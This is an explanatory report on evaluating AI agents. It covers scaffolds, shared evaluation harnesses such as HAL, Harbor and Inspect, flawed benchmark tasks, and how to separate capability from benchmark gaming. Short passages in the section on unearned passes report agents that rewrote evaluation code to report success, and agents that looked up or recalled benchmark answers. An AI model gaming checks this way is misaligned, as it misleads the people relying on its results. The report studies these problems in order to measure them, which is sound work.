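# Evaluating AI agents: shared test harnesses and how to tell capability from benchmark gaming

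## What an agent benchmark score measures

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, browsing the web and querying databases. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for agents, with an automatic check that accepts or rejects each attempt. The main result is usually the *pass rate*, the share of attempts that the check accepts, whether or not the agent really did the task. People rely on these figures when deciding whether to release, fund or deploy agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, object that recording only a pass or fail discards the agent's actions and reasoning.

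### One task from start to finish

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of software issues that programmers have already resolved. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and included tests. One task, cited in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django's login function was querying the database even when there was no username to look up, and the original programmer fixed this by making the function exit early.

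Suppose an agent now gets the same issue. The *evaluation harness* is the software that sets up tasks, runs agents on them, records what happens and computes scores. It first starts a container, a sealed-off workspace holding Django's code from before the fix. Whoever configured the container has already decided how much memory and processor time it gets, whether it can reach the internet, and how much of the project's history it includes. That history may contain the fix the agent is supposed to write. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, describes a change to the official SWE-bench Pro environment for this reason.

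The *scaffold* then takes over. It consists of the prompts, tools, memory handling and control loop that turn a model into an agent. It assembles the model's input, which includes general instructions, the issue and a description of each tool. The *model* is the language model alone, with a stated reasoning setting and none of the surrounding software. It replies with a request, such as to search the code for the login function. The scaffold carries out the search in the container, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. After dozens of rounds, the model may have found the file, added two lines, run a few existing tests and reported that the job was finished, or the scaffold may have stopped it at a limit on steps, time or money.

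Each part of that loop can change the outcome, including the available tools, how the scaffold trims text that has grown too long, how random the model's sampling is, and the step limit. The company hosting the model also matters. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran the same open models through several hosting companies and got empty answers from some and truncated ones from others.

When the agent stops, the *verifier* decides whether the attempt passes. A verifier can be a set of tests, a script or a judging model. For the Django task, the harness applies the agent's code change (the patch) to the project and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. "Pass-to-pass" tests passed before the patch and catch changes that break something else. The attempt passes only if every test does. *Characterizing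 the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes explicitly that a nearly complete fix scores the same as no valid patch.

The harness also keeps the *trajectory*, or *log*, a record of the agent's actions and observations in one attempt. It then computes the score, which involves more choices. Evaluators can legitimately require at least one success in three tries, or success in all three. An agent that succeeds on three attempts out of four will pass 98% of the time under the first rule and 42% of the time under the second. Evaluators may also leave tasks out. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems.

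A single benchmark percentage depends on many settings. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, reports a Terminal-Bench result for qwen3.7-plus with thinking mode on, running in version 2.1.211 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. Temperature was 1.0 and top-p 0.95 (both control randomness). Output was limited to 65,536 tokens and each attempt to five hours, and the score was averaged over three attempts.

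The word "harness" in that title means a scaffold, and the term will often confuse readers of this literature. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an "evaluation harness" from an "agent harness (or scaffold)". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tools and "harness" for the loop that runs them, but notes that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. This report uses "scaffold" for the instructions and the loop together, "evaluation harness" for the testing software, and *agent* or *system* for one model running in one scaffold.

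### The benchmarks that recur

- SWE-bench Verified: 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI kept after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of them for unfair tests and vague descriptions.
- SWE-bench Pro: 1,865 longer coding tasks from 41 projects, of which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, published 731 and kept the rest private.
- Terminal-Bench: command-line jobs such as configuring a system or training a model. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with an instruction, a container, tests and a reference solution, as *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0.
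- GAIA: 466 questions by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, that are simple for people but require web browsing and other tools.
- TAU-bench (also written τ-bench): customer-service conversations in which a second model plays the customer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, compare the database at the end with the state it should be in.
- CORE-Bench: 270 tasks from 90 scientific papers, in which the agent reruns the published code and answers questions about the results, as *CORE-Bench* (2024) sets out.

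### The system's score and the model's ability

A score of 58% on Terminal-Bench reports how a system performed on that benchmark, and it is risky to infer from it that the model can do 58% of such work. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) collected leaderboard entries for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found scores from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in a scaffold named ForgeCode. The model was the same in each entry, but different teams submitted them, so the scaffold may not be the only thing that varied. They argue that comparing two such scores means comparing two systems.

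One remedy is a *locked-scaffold comparison*, in which every model runs in the same scaffold. This helps, but a scaffold can suit one model and hinder another. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks of a corrected CORE-Bench in a scaffold called CORE-Agent, while GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning solved 51.3%. In OpenAI's own Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 reached 94.9%, so testing it only in CORE-Agent would have badly underestimated it. A *factorial comparison* runs several models in each of several scaffolds, which can separate the model's effect on the score from the scaffold's, but it costs several times as much.

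Two further properties are easy to confuse. *Run-to-run consistency* is how often the same agent gives the same result when someone repeats or slightly varies a task. *Ranking reliability* is how similar a ranking would be with new tasks, scaffolds or benchmarks of the same kind. An agent can get the same results every time on a benchmark's 89 tasks, yet it might rank differently on another set of tasks.

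### Scores that are too high, and too low

A pass is *unearned* when the verifier accepts an attempt that does not show the ability the task's designers meant to test. Sometimes the agent finds the official answer instead of working it out. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports eight cases on AssistantBench, a web-search benchmark, in which an agent found the answer in an online copy of the dataset or in a paper. A model can also reproduce answers it saw in training, without searching. When OpenAI probed three models from three companies, each reproduced fixes or task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified.

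*Reward hacking* is a narrower term for when an agent gets credit by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that rewrote evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of what they had done. When tests are weak, an agent can also make an honest attempt and pass without solving the task. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the programmer's own fix under automatically generated tests. A patch can behave differently without being wrong, so the figure isn't a direct count of bad fixes, but it shows how loosely the official tests constrain behaviour.

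The scaffold can also contain benchmark answers. TAU-bench's official repository included a scaffold whose worked examples contained tasks from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after paying for the runs, and they discarded the results.

A failed task also doesn't always mean that the agent's solution was wrong. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. The rate will not hold for the whole benchmark, because the reviewed tasks were ones o3 struggled with, but the 82 flawed tasks still make up 16% of all 500. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

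Terminal-Bench had a similar problem. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. After repairs, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic suggests suspecting the task first if a frontier model never passes it in a great many attempts.

An able model can also fail a sound task because the scaffold lacks a tool or the container lacks memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and least resources. On three other benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed runs. Some of those runs may have failed for other reasons, so obstacles probably caused fewer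 than 40% of the failures.

Some verdicts are also debatable. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, tested on a successor to TAU-bench, found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that got the customer a better result than the designers had foreseen. The verifier recorded a failure, while Anthropic considers it a creative solution. An airline might disagree with Anthropic.

An invented example shows how the two kinds of error combine. An agent attempts 100 tasks and passes 60. Someone reads the logs and finds that 15 of the passes are unearned. Of the 40 failures, 10 come from broken tasks. The reported score is 60%, but genuine solves on sound tasks are

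$$\frac{60-15}{100-10}=\frac{45}{90}=50\%.$$

The two kinds of error partly cancel out. An auditor who checked only for broken tasks would change the score to 60 of 90, or 67%, which is further from 50% than the original score. Checking only for unearned passes would give 45%.

The 50% also depends on a decision to count the 15 unearned passes as failures. An agent that looked up an answer might have been able to work it out, and the log usually doesn't show whether it could. If those 15 tasks are left out, the rate is 45 of 75, or 60% again. If the agent could have solved all 15, its true rate on sound tasks would be 67%. The agent therefore demonstrated a 50% success rate in this run, but its ability may well be higher.

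### Where tuning ends and gaming begins

*Benchmark gaming* is any practice, by an agent or its developer, that raises a score without raising the ability that readers take the score to measure. Much work on scaffolds is not gaming. A developer who stops an agent from losing track of long outputs, for example, has built a better agent. At the other extreme, a lookup table of answers could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks, as *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) points out. People disagree about which practices between these extremes count as gaming.

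Kapoor and colleagues' main example is STeP, then the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. STeP scored 35.8%, over ten points ahead of the next agent, using ready-made procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. To open a Reddit user's profile, for instance, it added "/user/" and the user's name to the current web address, a method that would fail if the site changed its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues do not accuse STeP's developers of cheating, because the design suits their aim of handling fixed tasks known in advance. But the score would mislead a company choosing an agent for unfamiliar websites.

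The same code can be fair tuning or gaming, depending on what the score is supposed to show, so inspecting the code will not settle which it is. Benchmark designers often leave the score's purpose vague. Tuning can also turn into gaming gradually. Nadgir and colleagues describe "benchmark-specific adaptation", in which developers adjust prompts, timeouts or recovery rules after watching an agent fail. Each change may be reasonable, but together they may still fit the agent to the quirks of one set of tasks.

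The most useful test of a gain in score is whether it holds on tasks the developer did not work with. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes such a procedure on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 36 tasks for development and 53 held back for the final measurement. This guards against memorised solutions, but with 53 tasks the standard error on a score near 50% is about seven points, so a modest gain may be indistinguishable from noise. The held-back tasks also come from Terminal-Bench, so they don't test whether the gain extends to other kinds of tasks.

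Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose that the broader the claim, the more the held-back material should differ from what developers see. New examples are enough for a narrow claim, but a broad one requires new tasks or domains. Of the 17 agent benchmarks they examined in 2024, only 5 had suitable held-back material or planned to add it. They argue that benchmark designers should be responsible for preventing shortcuts, because closing a shortcut once is easier than inspecting every agent for it. Nadgir and colleagues later tried such a test, running Codex CLI agents on 19 CORE-Bench-style tasks drawn mostly from new fields such as physics and engineering. The best agents still scored near the maximum, so high scores did not depend on the original disciplines, at least for that general-purpose scaffold.

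Evaluators also disagree about whether to fit the scaffold to each model. Epoch AI warns that doing so encourages developers to raise their benchmark scores by trial and error and undermines comparisons between models. But GPT-5.4's score of 51.3% in CORE-Agent shows that a scaffold not fitted to a model can understate its capability. Epoch recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and the leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do.

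### From question-answering tests to agents

When *AI Agents That Matter* appeared in July 2024, shared evaluation harnesses already existed for language models on their own. The two best known, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness, send a model prompts, collect its text responses and score them by a common procedure, which is nearly all that a question-answering test requires.

Agents are harder to evaluate because they change the environment they are tested in. WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user may post, so running the posting tasks one after another makes the later ones more likely to fail. Scoring scripts also assumed particular agent designs, so developers with other designs wrote their own scripts. Kapoor and colleagues found that the evaluations of STeP and of LATS, a coding agent, each marked some wrong solutions as correct and dropped some tasks. Such errors were harder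 to catch because evaluations were expensive. A single run through SWE-bench could cost more than $8,000 at a cap of $4 per task, and few teams repeated their runs.

Accuracy scores could also mislead when nobody reported cost. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Kapoor and colleagues simply asked GPT-4 again, with a little more randomness, whenever its code failed the example tests. This matched the accuracy of the most elaborate agents, one of which, LATS, cost over 50 times as much. Readers of a leaderboard that showed only accuracy would have credited planning and reflection for gains that retries could explain. Kapoor and colleagues called for a standard evaluation framework built for agents, with cost recorded beside accuracy. *About HAL*, the project page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, cites these findings as a reason for building such a framework.

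## Why benchmarks run on separate software, and the attempts to share it

Kapoor and colleagues chose nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), but found only two on which anyone had already tested four or more of their chosen models in the same scaffold. Such results are scarce partly because agent benchmarks tend to come with their own software, and the work of connecting an agent to one benchmark rarely carries over to the next.

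### The integration problem

Benchmark designers decide what an agent is allowed to do, how it submits an answer and how to score it, and they have good reasons to choose differently. SWE-bench requires a code patch, GAIA requires a short answer, and TAU-bench requires the agent to leave a database in the right state. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 200 agent benchmarks since 2024.

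If m benchmarks and n agents each follow their own conventions, running every agent on every benchmark takes about m × n connections. With a common task format, each benchmark and each agent needs only one connection to that format, or m + n in total. Harbor, the framework that Shi and colleagues extended, supported more than 80 benchmarks and 22 agents in May 2026. Taking 80 as the number of benchmarks, the two arrangements need

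$$80\times 22=1{,}760 \quad\text{and}\quad 80+22=102$$

connections. A 23rd agent would need 80 more without the common format and one more with it.

Kapoor and colleagues report that before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. At that rate, 1,760 connections would take one person about 34 years, and 102 would take about two. The real saving is smaller, because nobody needs every pairing and an adapter that other people will rely on needs more checking than a private script. Harbor's adapters, for example, received over 10,000 review comments on GitHub.

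### What the HAL team ran into

HAL's developers published a list of the problems they encountered in 21,730 runs with nine models. Many involved the companies that host models, which offer the same features through incompatible interfaces. HAL therefore uses LiteLLM, a library that translates requests into each company's format. LiteLLM checked for the names of OpenAI's o-series models to decide whether a model accepted a reasoning setting, so GPT-5's reasoning setting did not work until someone updated the library. Settings with the same name can also mean different things. LiteLLM allows Anthropic's models 4,096 reasoning tokens at "high", while OpenAI does not disclose what its levels mean.

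The model behind a name can change too. Together AI, a hosting company, switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version the day it was released and kept the old name. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other hosts, could by default send one request to a copy of the model that stores its numbers in 4 bits and the next to an 8-bit copy. An evaluator who repeats a test and gets a different score may therefore not know whether the agent is inconsistent or the model has changed.

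Some scaffolds fail silently when a host rejects a request because too many have arrived at once. They carry on without the reply or stop, rather than waiting and trying again, and the evaluation harness records a wrong answer. Running many tasks in parallel saves time but makes such rejections more likely.

A benchmark should freeze the versions of the libraries it uses so that results stay comparable over the years, but new models often need new libraries. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it dropped the `stop_keyword` option, which broke several scaffolds. Their developers had to change the code before they could test the new models, and this made comparison with older results harder. HAL also depended on Weave, a logging library, and one bug in Weave took months to resolve even though the HAL team had direct access to Weave's engineers.

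The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or just under $2 each. Running one agent through ScienceAgentBench cost $13 on average across the models, while Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, cost over $450. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, and they ran most other combinations only once. A shared harness can save repeated engineering, but it doesn't reduce what the model companies charge.

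This evidence is specific and comes first-hand from people who had to fix the problems. Nobody reran the evaluations with and without each fault, so the evidence does not show how often each problem changed a score.

### Commercial reasons to stay separate

Developers also have commercial reasons to report results in their own scaffolds. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies tune products such as Claude Code and Codex to their own models. They choose prompts and tools to suit the model, and often train the model further to suit the scaffold. A company that switched to a neutral scaffold would risk a lower score. On 82 hard tasks selected by Shi and colleagues, for instance, GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, which is not tied to any model company.

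This explanation of why companies choose their scaffolds is an inference from their incentives. They also have a legitimate reason to make the same choice, since customers buy the whole product. Someone deciding whether to pay for Codex needs to know how well GPT-5.5 works in Codex, and a score from Terminus-2 would help little with that.

### How HAL runs an evaluation

HAL asks very little of a scaffold. An evaluation goes as follows.

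1. The scaffold's developer writes a Python function named `run`, which takes in tasks and returns the agent's answers. The benchmark's side supplies the task data, any files, the limits and the scoring procedure.
2. An evaluator starts everything with one command. HAL creates a separate environment for each task, either a container or a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Developers can also run tasks directly on their own computers for quick trials.
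3. HAL copies the task's files into the environment and calls `run`. The benchmark's own software sits in a different environment, so the agent can use current libraries while the scoring code keeps its old ones.
4. Weave records every model call, with its settings and token counts, and labels it with the task it belongs to. HAL works out the cost from a table of prices.
5. HAL stops agents that exceed the time limit, copies their output and logs back, and deletes the machine so that it stops costing money.
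6. The benchmark's scoring procedure checks the answers, and HAL puts accuracy and cost on the leaderboard.

HAL uses hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts an evaluation that had taken weeks to hours. But HAL's timings are unreliable, because machines competing for the same model service can slow a run down.

HAL accepts almost any scaffold because it leaves everything inside `run` to the scaffold. Two agents on HAL may therefore differ in their prompts, memory and tools, but HAL runs them under the same conditions and records what each did and how much it cost. HAL's developers also wrote a general-purpose scaffold that works on several benchmarks, but they used it alongside specialised ones.

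The website for Princeton University's *HAL* now lists 26,597 runs and offers the full logs for download. The logs are encrypted so that automated scrapers don't carry benchmark answers into training data. The team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability, and the leading entries date from 2025. A shared leaderboard still needs money and staff after the software is built.

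### How Harbor ports a benchmark

Harbor began as the software for Terminal-Bench, and it extends that benchmark's four-part task format (instruction, environment, tests and solution) to other benchmarks. For the Django login bug described earlier, the instruction would be the text of the issue, and the environment would be a container with the old code. The tests would be the two groups that SWE-bench runs, and the solution would be the original programmer's patch. Harbor's developers run the solution, which the agent never needs, to check that the task can be passed.

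An *adapter* converts an existing benchmark into this format. Its author translates the tasks, rebuilds the environment with the right libraries, network access and memory limits, and connects the scoring code. The author then runs the reference solutions, which should all pass. An automatic reviewer, one to three trained people and a team lead examine the adapter before it joins Harbor.

Running the reference solutions exposed faults in the original benchmarks. In SWE-bench Pro, 15 of the 731 public tasks had invalid reference patches, and the reference solutions for 9 more timed out. The scoring script of DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, needed 11 corrections before it accepted the benchmark's own answers. Harbor requires such changes to be documented, because a corrected script may give a different score from the published one.

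A translation can look faithful and still change the results, through a slightly different prompt or default setting. Harbor therefore requires a *parity experiment*. The author runs the same agent, with the same model, tools and settings, on the original benchmark and on the Harbor version, normally three times each. For each version the author reports the mean score and its standard error,

$$s_{\bar x}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}},$$

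where s is the standard deviation across the k runs. The adapter passes if the two means agree within a margin consistent with their standard errors.

This requires an agent that works in both the original benchmark and Harbor. If the original already uses an agent that Harbor supports, such as Claude Code, the author only has to match versions and settings. If the original was a question-answering test with no agent, the author copies the test and adds an agent to the copy. If the original has its own unusual agent, the author moves that agent into Harbor.

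Shi and colleagues deserve credit for testing equivalence, but the evidence is much stronger for some adapters than for others. Some parity experiments cover the whole benchmark, while the one for SWE-bench Pro covers 100 tasks and the one for CyberGym, a security benchmark, covers 10 of 1,507. With ten tasks, each pass adds ten percentage points to the score, so the experiment could catch a badly broken adapter but not a modest bias. With only three runs of each version, the standard errors are rough estimates, and a noisy benchmark makes it easier for two versions that differ to appear equivalent.

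Harbor has users beyond its developers. Terminal-Bench's instructions are to run it in Harbor, with one command that specifies the benchmark version, scaffold, model and number of attempts. NVIDIA documents how to use Harbor tasks on its evaluation platform. Marin, an open project for developing language models, uses Harbor to run benchmarks including Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and GAIA.

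### How Inspect divides the work

*Inspect*, which the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs, dates from May 2024. It covers question-answering tests as well as agents and builds each evaluation from three components. A *dataset* holds the prompts and the correct answers or grading guidance. A *solver* produces an answer, either with one call to a model or with a complete agent, and a *scorer* grades it.

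One of Inspect's examples is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, on a Linux machine. For each challenge in the dataset, Inspect starts a container and copies in the challenge's files. The solver is a simple built-in agent that reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Its tools run shell commands and Python code inside the container. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit, which the evaluator can set in messages, tokens, time or money. The scorer then checks whether the answer contains the flag, and Inspect saves a log that people can read in a viewer.

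An evaluator can replace the solver without changing the dataset or scorer, even with a commercial product such as Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI. Inspect resembles Harbor in this respect, but evaluators have to write more of the evaluation in Python. Its documentation also covers containment in more detail, which matters to the UK AI Security Institute because it tests dangerous capabilities. The institute classifies isolation by which tools the model can use, how well the setup protects the host computer, and what the model can reach over the network.

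Using Inspect does not guarantee comparable scores, because many of the choices that affect scores are made in the evaluation file. The capture-the-flag example allows the agent up to three submissions. An evaluator who allowed only one would get lower scores from the same agent. One of Inspect's built-in scorers uses a model to grade answers, and unless the evaluator names a grader, the model under test grades itself. Two models compared with that default would therefore have different graders.

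Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Kapoor and colleagues describe this collection as community driven, so people outside the institute evidently contribute to it, but its size is weak evidence of how many organisations rely on the software. Inspect can now also run Harbor's tasks through Meridian Labs' *Inspect Harbor*, and the institute's *Evals* page lists Harbor datasets next to Inspect's own. The example commands for *Inspect Harbor* name a set of tasks and a model but no scaffold, so they run with a default one. A Terminal-Bench score obtained that way may not be comparable with one from Claude Code in Harbor, even though the tasks are the same.

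### New bugs and moving standards

Adapters can add faults of their own. GAIA2 is a benchmark of simulated apps in which events happen while the agent is working, and its verifier waits for some of those events. Human reviewers in the audit by Shi and colleagues examined four GAIA2 tasks. In all four, Harbor's adapter never triggered the events, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did.

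The adapter had already been through Harbor's checks, in which the reference solutions passed on all 800 tasks and the parity experiment covered 100. The adapter has two modes, which may explain why the checks missed the fault. The parity experiment used GAIA2's own default agent, whereas command-line agents such as Claude Code reach the simulated apps by a different route. Shi and colleagues do not say where the fault lay, but a parity experiment with one agent can easily miss a bug that affects only other agents. A bug in a shared adapter affects everyone who uses the adapter, but it needs fixing only once, and people outside the team can look for it in the public code and logs.

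A shared standard can also change while keeping the same name. Scale Labs first ran its SWE-bench Pro leaderboard with SWE-Agent, a scaffold that gives models a purpose-built interface for editing code. Deng and colleagues' early version of the leaderboard allowed 250 turns with no cap on cost, and the best entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.7% of the tasks. In October 2025 the team added mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler scaffold, and Deng and colleagues called its results comparable for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 they removed some outdated or unintended tests. Morph, a software vendor that tracks the leaderboard, reported that by September 2026 the top three public entries used mini-SWE-agent and the leader had reached 61.5%.

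Better models probably explain much of the rise from 43.7% to 61.5%, but the scaffold and the tests also changed, and the two figures alone are not enough to tell how much each change contributed. The check with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sensible, but it does not establish that the two scaffolds are interchangeable for other models, which may depend more on the tools that mini-SWE-agent leaves out.

The original SWE-bench team handles this better. It also uses mini-SWE-agent as a standard scaffold, and its leaderboard shows the version number for each entry. The team makes general fixes and clarifies the prompt, but says it does not tune the setup for higher scores. Readers can see when two entries used different versions, although a new number doesn't always mean that anything relevant changed.

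### Should every model run in one fixed framework?

HAL, Harbor and Inspect all allow different scaffolds, but Zhu and colleagues argue that comparisons between models should use the same scaffold and environment for every model on every benchmark. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks, tools and success criteria. A shared framework would fix how the agent's instructions are laid out, how the agent stores its history and calls tools, and what happens when a call is malformed.

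Small differences between scaffolds can affect whether a model completes a task. If a model writes a tool call with a stray comma, a strict scaffold rejects the call and the task may fail, while a lenient one repairs the call and continues. Scaffolds also differ in how much guidance they give the model. BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, uses a prompt of about 200 words that mostly sets out the answer format. The prompt in smolagents, a general-purpose scaffold, is about 2,000 words long and includes worked examples and a planning procedure.

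Zhu and colleagues compare their proposal to a wind tunnel, where engineers hold the air speed and temperature constant to compare two wings. To address the worry that a standard would slow innovation, they would use it only to compare models, and companies could still build their products however they liked. They would also number each version of the framework, discuss changes in public, and not compare scores across versions.

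Zhu and colleagues also propose keeping the outside world the same from run to run. A test that uses live web search may become easier or harder as pages change, so their framework would use saved copies. This makes the test less realistic, because real agents have to cope with a changing web. Zhu and colleagues accept that loss and liken the test to a written exam, which is less realistic than a job but makes comparisons fairer. That seems right for comparing models, though it makes the results a weaker guide to how an agent will perform in use.

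A more serious difficulty is that a fixed scaffold can fit one model badly, as CORE-Agent did GPT-5.4. Suppose that the score of model i in scaffold j is

$$S_{ij}=\mu+M_i+H_j+I_{ij}.$$

Here μ is the overall average, M the model's general strength, H the scaffold's general strength, and I how well this model and this scaffold fit each other. The difference between two models in the same scaffold is then

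$$S_{1j}-S_{2j}=(M_1-M_2)+(I_{1j}-I_{2j}).$$

Fixing the scaffold removes H but not the difference in how well each model fits the scaffold. Similarly, a wind tunnel test at one speed can favour the wing better suited to that speed. Zhu and colleagues reject Claude Code and Codex as standards because a rival's model would be working in a scaffold designed for another model. They recommend smolagents, which no competing model developer owns, but a scaffold can still favour one model unintentionally.

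A working framework of this kind gives evidence for both sides. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, moved seven benchmarks into one fixed scaffold and compared the results with published scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 26.6 points on a database test, apparently because a structured way of calling tools prevented formatting errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost between 11 and 36 points on the three parts of τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench. On the retail part of TAU-bench the order of two models reversed:

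| Model | Published score | Score in UniACE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |

The reversal supports the complaint that scores from separate scaffolds are hard to interpret. It also counts against treating the fixed scaffold as neutral. GPT-4o is the newer and generally stronger model, and *UniACE* suggests that its wordier output delayed tool calls or broke the expected format. That looks more like a poor fit with the scaffold than a lack of ability. The published scores did not come from fresh runs, so other differences between the setups may have contributed. *UniACE* claims only that a shared scaffold turns a hidden condition into a stated one and does not remove its effect.

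One reply is to keep the fixed scaffold as plain as possible, so that it has fewer features that might favour particular models. An earlier version of the SWE-bench leaderboard describes giving every model a command line and a simple loop, with no special tools. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also describes a simple loop. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research organisation Center for AI Safety (CAIS), gives fairness as the reason for using one setup for all models.

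Even a simple scaffold involves choices that affect scores, including which instructions and tools to provide. Epoch AI tells models not to modify the tests, because a model that reorganised the code and its tests together might fail the official tests even if its design was sound. Terminus-2 offers only a command line, with no built-in tools for images or the web, so Shi and colleagues caution against blaming the model for every failure.

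Fixed scaffolds also go out of date. HAL's developers found that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench in a scaffold based on Claude Code than in the CORE-Agent scaffold they had been using. They corrected some grading errors by hand, which raised the score to 95.5%, and declared the benchmark solved. Developers can use version numbers to show when a scaffold has been replaced, but they then have to rerun earlier models to keep the scores comparable.

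These limits support Epoch AI's recommendation to use standard scaffolds to compare models and commercial products to find out the most a system can do. Shi and colleagues did both in their largest evaluation, running eight models in Terminus-2 and in the scaffolds built by the models' own companies. With three attempts at each of 6,627 tasks, the evaluation cost more than $300,000. No model ran in a rival company's scaffold, so the results can't show whether a scaffold such as Claude Code is better in general or mainly better for Claude.

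## Experiments that keep the model and change the scaffold

Many public leaderboard results suggest that scaffolds matter. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in the leaderboard's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models in the standard scaffold were closer together, scoring between 41.0% and 45.9%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected several such cases in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, but they acknowledge that this evidence is weak, because different teams built the scaffolds with different budgets and the scaffolds differ in many ways at once. They therefore ran a factorial comparison, testing every model in every scaffold on the same tasks.

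### Three models in three scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues chose GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because the three models had nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard in April 2026 (44.6, 45.4 and 45.3). They drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, roughly preserving the benchmark's mix of difficulty, and allowed each agent 50 steps per task. They ran each of the nine combinations twice.

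The minimal scaffold adds every step to the model's input in order, passes on raw error messages and does not retry a failed tool call. The improved scaffold summarises older steps, brings back the relevant ones, offers fewer tools with shorter descriptions, and retries after temporary failures. The full scaffold also checks the agent's work after each step, detects repeated actions, and can return to an earlier state when something goes wrong. The pass rates, averaged over the two runs, were:

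| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 | Variance between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0% | 52.0% | 52.5% | 1.72 |
| Improved | 58.5% | 59.0% | 56.5% | 1.17 |
| Full | 63.5% | 60.5% | 65.5% | 4.22 |
| Variance between scaffolds | 12.17 | 13.72 | 29.56 | |

A variance here is the average squared distance from the mean. GPT-5.4 averages 59.0% across the three scaffolds, so its variance between scaffolds is

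$$\frac{(55.0-59.0)^2+(58.5-59.0)^2+(63.5-59.0)^2}{3}=\frac{16+0.25+20.25}{3}=12.17.$$

The three models average 58.0% in the improved scaffold, so the variance between models there is

$$\frac{(56.5-58.0)^2+(58.5-58.0)^2+(59.0-58.0)^2}{3}=\frac{2.25+0.25+1}{3}=1.17.$$

The three scaffold variances average 18.48 and the three model variances average 2.37, which gives the headline ratio of 7.8. Variance uses squared deviations, which exaggerates the contrast. In percentage points, the ratio is the square root of 7.8, or about 2.8.

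By the formula in the previous section, the scaffold accounts for about 88% of the total variance in this table's scores, the model for 3%, and how well the two fit together for 9%. That 9% also includes any remaining noise in the scores.

Zhang and colleagues also count ranking reversals, in which two models swap places between two scaffolds. The table's three pairs of models and three pairs of scaffolds allow nine reversals, and six occur. GLM-5.1 trails GPT-5.4 in the minimal and improved scaffolds but leads it in the full one, which makes two reversals. Kimi K2.6 trails both other models in the minimal scaffold, leads both in the improved one and trails both again in the full one, which adds two reversals for each pair.

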